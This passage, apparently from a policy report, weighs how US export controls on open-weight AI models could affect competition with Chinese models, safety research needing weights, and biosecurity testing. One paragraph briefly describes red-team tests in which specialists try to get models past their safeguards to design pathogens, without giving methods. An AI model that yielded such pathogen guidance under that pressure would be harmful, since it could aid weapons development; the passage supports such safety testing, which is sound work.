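Opponents of a narrower exclusion expect it to drive foreign users to Chinese models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalising open models would hand leadership in them to other countries. According to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), the former official Saif Khan predicted after the June order to Anthropic that much of the world would prefer Chinese open models to advanced American ones, "at least on the margin". *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July letter from supporters of open models published on Microsoft's website, says that open-source software now underlies most of the internet and many military systems.

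None of this measures the effect of a rule on publication. Khan was reacting to the loss of hosted access, which a rule on open weights would not cause. The letter plausibly explains why open models attract loyal users, but it does not estimate how many would leave.

The best available evidence is the steep rise in Chinese open models' share of OpenRouter traffic, which shows that users will switch models quickly. But they switched while American developers were free to publish whatever they liked, so a publication rule cannot have been the cause. Price is a more likely cause. Fortune reports that GLM-5.2 costs $4.40 per million units of output and DeepSeek V4 costs $0.87.

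A rule limited to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would not have restricted any of the open models for which Epoch gives an estimate, so it would have had almost no immediate effect on competition. The larger risk is to future releases, because a developer that expects a licence dispute may decide early on to keep its next model closed, and the public would never learn why. A rule that also covered capable smaller models could do much more damage, because most open models from American developers are now of that kind.

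### What would researchers lose?

Some safety research is impossible without the weights. Researchers who want to trace how a model arrives at an answer need to examine its internal computations, and AISI notes that its own model transparency team relies on open models. Researchers with only hosted access cannot examine those computations, and they can lose access to the model whenever the provider withdraws it.

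The effect on safety research also depends on the threshold. Researchers could keep using every model that is already open, and many questions about how language models work do not require the newest one. But if a dangerous ability first appears in the most advanced models, researchers have to study it in those models. A count of published safety studies that used open weights, sorted by how close each model was to the frontier at the time, would be useful evidence. Without one, claims that a narrow rule would cripple safety research or leave it unharmed are guesses.

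There is better evidence of how export rules obstruct the testing of closed models for biological dangers. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes tests in which specialists ask a model to design pathogens and write laboratory instructions, try to get round its safeguards, and record what it produces. Those records may contain controlled information, and many of the specialists are foreign. If an American tester in Washington sends results about producing ricin to a British colleague in California, that may be a deemed export to the United Kingdom.

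The publication exclusion seldom helps, because companies keep their test questions and results confidential. A licence can take a month or more, while companies often finish testing in weeks. They can wait for the licence, leave foreign experts out, or test less. In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that export controls were among the obstacles to safety testing and asked for a general authorisation.

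The obstacle is smaller under the EAR than under the ITAR. The EAR allow certain biological technologies to be exported without a licence to the 43 members of the Australia Group, an association of mostly Western countries that works against chemical and biological weapons. The ITAR require approval for almost any foreigner. Bloomfield and colleagues do not say how many tests companies delayed or dropped. They also see a benefit in the controls, because a company that might be liable for releasing controlled information through its model has a reason to find out what information the model can reveal.

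They want BIS and the State Department to confirm that genuine safety tests are lawful, to answer licence requests by a fixed deadline, and to create exceptions for approved organisations that keep records and screen their staff. The sample clause would need the same exceptions, because if a licence for one foreign virologist took a month, BIS's 30 days would run out before the expert saw the results.
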